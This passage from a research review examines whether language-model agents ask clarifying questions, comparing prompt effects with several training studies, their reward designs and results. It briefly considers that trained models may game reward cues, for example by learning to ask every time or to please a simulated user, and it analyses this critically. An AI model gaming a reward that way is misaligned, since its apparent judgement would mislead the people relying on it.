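| From a busy user to a waiting one, with different instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 43 |
| From information to action tasks in a browser | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 |
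| From one study of office tasks to another | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 25 |
| From the scaffold with the least asking to the one with the most | Average of five models in *AM-Bench* | 18 |
| From Reflexion to Plan & Execute | GPT-5.2 | 12 |

The figure for the described user assumes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always asked about 1.1 questions per run when it asked any. The top two effects are too close to rank firmly, and each combines two changes. Most rows also describe a single model, often the one with the largest swing, so they show how unstable asking can be rather than what is typical. Rewording the invitation can have an even larger effect. In *Ambig-SWE*, it changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's ask rate by 72 points.

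The ranking omits session length because *SWE-INTERACT* measured how well agents used what they learned, not how often they chose to ask. The effects of unhelpful answers and real users on an agent's ask rate are also unknown.

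## What training models to ask shows about the default

Training offers evidence that prompting can't about whether a model already had the ability to ask good questions. If a small amount of training makes it ask well-aimed questions, even on kinds of task it wasn't trained on, it probably did. The ability was probably missing if the model needs a lot of training and improves only on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

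*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws the same distinction between training that brings out a latent ability and training that teaches a new one, and argues that bringing out a latent ability may take very little data. Because models with and without the latent ability can start from the same score and both improve with more data, the paper proposes measuring how much information about the task the model stores during training. None of the five training studies discussed below does this, so the argument here relies on how much data the training used and whether the gain generalized, which are cruder measures.

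Both signs have other possible explanations. A model that improves quickly may only have learned to ask every time, which looks like good judgement if every test task is incomplete. It may instead have learned what kind of question a particular simulated user accepts, or learned an easy skill that it lacked before. Improvement may be slow or local because a strong habit can take many examples to overcome, or because a poor reward taught the model cues that work in only one domain.

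A fair comparison also requires testing the untrained model with a firmly worded prompt, because firmer wording alone can make a model ask far more often, as it did with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in *Ambig-SWE*. If researchers test the untrained model only with a weak prompt, the gain from training may be no larger than a better prompt would have achieved.

### The HiL-Bench training run

Trinh and colleagues tested whether training could supply the judgement that they think agents lack. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and behavior that earns a high reward becomes more likely. They trained one copy of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 other tasks from each domain.

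Ask-F1 makes an awkward reward because the model would get only one score at the end of each task. They therefore split it into parts:

- +0.3 for each question that targets a blocker
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one
- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the model found

Solving the task adds nothing to the reward. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.55 (0.3 plus 0.25), and one that doesn't loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward when a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker (0.1 ÷ 0.65), even if most questions find nothing.

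The table shows the results. Trinh and colleagues plot recall and precision without giving figures, but report that both rose in both domains.

| Test tasks | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database | Pass@3 | 11% | no figure given | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software | Pass@3 | 1% | no figure given | 7% |

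With 30 test tasks per domain, the rises in pass@3 amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks, which could be due to chance. The Ask-F1 results are more reliable because each set of 30 tasks contains more than 100 blockers.

Training on one domain and testing on the other gave a little under half the Ask-F1 gain of training and testing on the same domain. Trinh and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. But both domains use the same strict ask tool, so a model that learned to ask narrow questions would score better in both without detecting any more gaps. Every task also has at least three blockers, and a model could learn to expect that.

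The rise in precision suggests that training did more than remove a reluctance to ask, because that alone would have raised recall and left precision about the same. Narrower phrasing could explain part of the rise, though.

The experiment doesn't show that training achieved more than a prompt could. Trinh and colleagues report no result for the untrained Qwen model with firmer instructions, although such instructions later greatly improved Codex's results on the benchmark. Fang and colleagues' list-and-filter method also improved the choice of questions without training. Their recall and precision figures for GPT-5.5 imply that its F1 score rose from about 24% to 43%, a gain similar in size to those from training Qwen. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

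The trained model wasn't tested on complete tasks either, so it may ask more unneeded questions than it did before training. Trinh and colleagues call the gap "a training problem, not a capability problem" on their company's blog. The results don't establish that, because training could equally have given the model a capability it lacked.

### Teaching a model which questions matter

*Asking What Matters* trains a model to choose useful questions about incomplete bug reports. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which kinds of missing information most reduce a coding agent's success rate. They sorted the contents of bug reports into six categories, such as error information and steps for reproducing the bug. They then wrote three versions of each of 500 reports, hiding different categories in each, and ran the agent on 700 of these versions. Its success rate was 43.8%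 with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

To divide the credit between categories, they fitted a statistical model that predicts success from which categories a report contains. They then calculated Shapley values. A category's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction when it is added to each possible combination of the others. Scaled to add up to 1, the values are:

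| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | 0.143 |
| Expected behavior | 0.105 |
| External references | 0.065 |

The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. The values also average the size of each effect and ignore its direction, so a high weight doesn't by itself prove that the information helped.

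The weights are one of four equal parts of the reward. The other three are the shares of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer, that are specific to the report, and that the full report can answer. A set of questions that fails one check earns nothing from the later ones.

The researchers first trained Qwen3 8B to imitate 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 further reports, all from projects outside the test. For each of 250 incomplete reports, the trained model asked a simulated user its questions before a separate coding agent started work.

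| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 8B after imitation only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 8B after both stages | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report | – | 41.6% |

The fully trained model closed 75% of the performance gap between asking no questions and having the full report, compared with 69% for GPT-5. That difference is only three tasks, but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

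After imitation alone, the model often asked generic questions or asked about details already in the report. This is weak evidence that, at least in a small model, the skill of choosing good questions is missing. If the model had only lacked the habit of asking, 3,000 examples might have been enough to fix that. The evidence is weak because the main comparison doesn't include Qwen3 8B before any training, with or without a good prompt, and imitation could even have made its questions worse.

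The study provides little evidence about when to ask, because the model's only job is to produce questions and every report is incomplete. On one report it asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report couldn't answer. The researchers think this restraint is probably a by-product of the reward. They didn't test whether the model would also ask nothing when a report was complete.

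### ClarifyCoder: more questions from imitation alone

*ClarifyCoder*, an earlier study by Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), fits the idea of a latent ability better. They had Google's Gemini rewrite 10,000 programming problems to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and write questions that would resolve each flaw. They then trained DeepSeek Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on nearly 30,000 examples to imitate these questions.

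After training, the model asked a question in 63.61% of its replies to unclear versions of 164 short programming problems, up from 24.12%. It asked a good question in 51.93% of replies, up from 21.29%, so the share of its questions that were good fell only from 88% to 82%. We would expect such a large increase in asking, with little loss of quality, if the model had been reluctant to ask before training.

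The results from training on less data support the same conclusion. In a related series of runs, training on 2,191 of the examples, mixed with ordinary coding exercises, raised the ask rate to 43.35%, and training on the full set raised it to 57.42%. About 7% of the examples produced 58% of the gain. Wu and colleagues did not try smaller amounts, so we don't know whether a few dozen examples would have been enough.

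Wu and colleagues' study is also the only one of the five that seriously tried to get the same result by prompting. They gave the untrained model between one and five worked examples, or told it to reason step by step, but no version came close to the trained model. They did not try urging it to ask as strongly as the firmest wording in *Ambig-SWE* does, so they may not have tested the prompt that would work best.

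The paper doesn't report how often the trained model asks about complete problems, but the model's coding results suggest a limit. On the original problems, it wrote correct code at the first attempt 74.85% of the time, compared with 73.62% before training. If it was as free to ask about these problems as about the unclear ones, it asked instead of coding on at most about a quarter of them. Its separation would then be at least 0.38, which would mean it had not simply learned to ask every time.

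However, the questions didn't lead to better programs. On the unclear problems, the trained model's final code was correct 29.38% of the time, compared with 41.95% for the untrained model, even though the trained model received answers to its questions. This may be because it had learned only to reply with questions and sometimes kept asking when it should have written code.

### Dialogue and tool-use agents

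In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to make travel and restaurant bookings in conversation. They rewarded the model for the format of its replies and for another model's rating of its questions, but not for whether the booking succeeded. The success rate still rose from 25.63% with prompting alone to 46.17%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82.

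Some of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of conversation, because the training and test conversations come from the same part of one collection. A reply also gets full marks for format only if it contains a question, which favours asking even when nothing is missing. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise unnecessary questions, and they don't report how many the model asked, though the shorter conversations suggest that it didn't ask excessively. They also give only one prompted result for the untrained model, and a stronger invitation to ask might have narrowed the difference.

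The opposite problem appears in Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to ask questions on behalf of a separate customer-service agent. The reward measures how much an answer helps the model predict what the user wants:

Reward = log-probability of the user's true goal after the answer − log-probability before the question

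The log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Staying silent scores zero, and a question that only adds confusion scores below zero, which directly discourages the model from asking unneeded questions.

This model intervened 4.2 times per task before training and 1.3 times after training on 500 retail conversations. Training also raised the success rate of the agent it helped, from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail tasks and from 13.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, though the airline gain is only about two of 50 tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate was 23.6% without questions and about 27% with the trained model.

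The untrained model was set up to ask questions and asked too many, so training did not have to overcome a default of silence. Training improved its judgement of when to ask, apparently with little data and with some carry-over to a new domain. This weakens the argument that easy training suggests a latent ability, because a model that seemed to lack judgement also improved quickly. One could reply that the judgement was latent too, but then it is hard to see what result would count as evidence that an ability was missing.

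The study also shows why a gain in one domain is weak evidence that the model had lacked an ability. When Deng and colleagues replaced their reward with another model's rating of each question, the success rate stayed at 18.3% on retail tasks but fell to 8.0% on airline tasks. The model and the training domain were the same, so whether the gain carried over to airline tasks depended partly on the reward.

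### Why easy training does not explain the silence

Even if a little training brings out a latent ability, earlier training may not have suppressed it, because a model that had seen few clarifying questions might also respond quickly to examples. None of the five studies compares a model before and after its developer trained it to be helpful or to complete tasks.

Training results don't rule out the situational view either. A model trained with a simulated user who always replies may ask more because it has learned to expect an answer. Testing it where nobody replies would show whether it has learned when asking is worthwhile or has just learned to ask.

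A better training experiment would use equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks, starting with a few dozen examples and then adding more. It would test the model in a new domain with unfamiliar users. It could vary the users as *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) does, by giving them 20 different preferences about how the agent interacts with them and keeping eight of these out of training.

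The key comparison would be between the trained model and the untrained model under its best prompt. If a few dozen examples raised the trained model's separation to that level and further training added little, the model probably already had the ability. If separation kept rising well beyond what any prompt could achieve, training was probably teaching the model something new.
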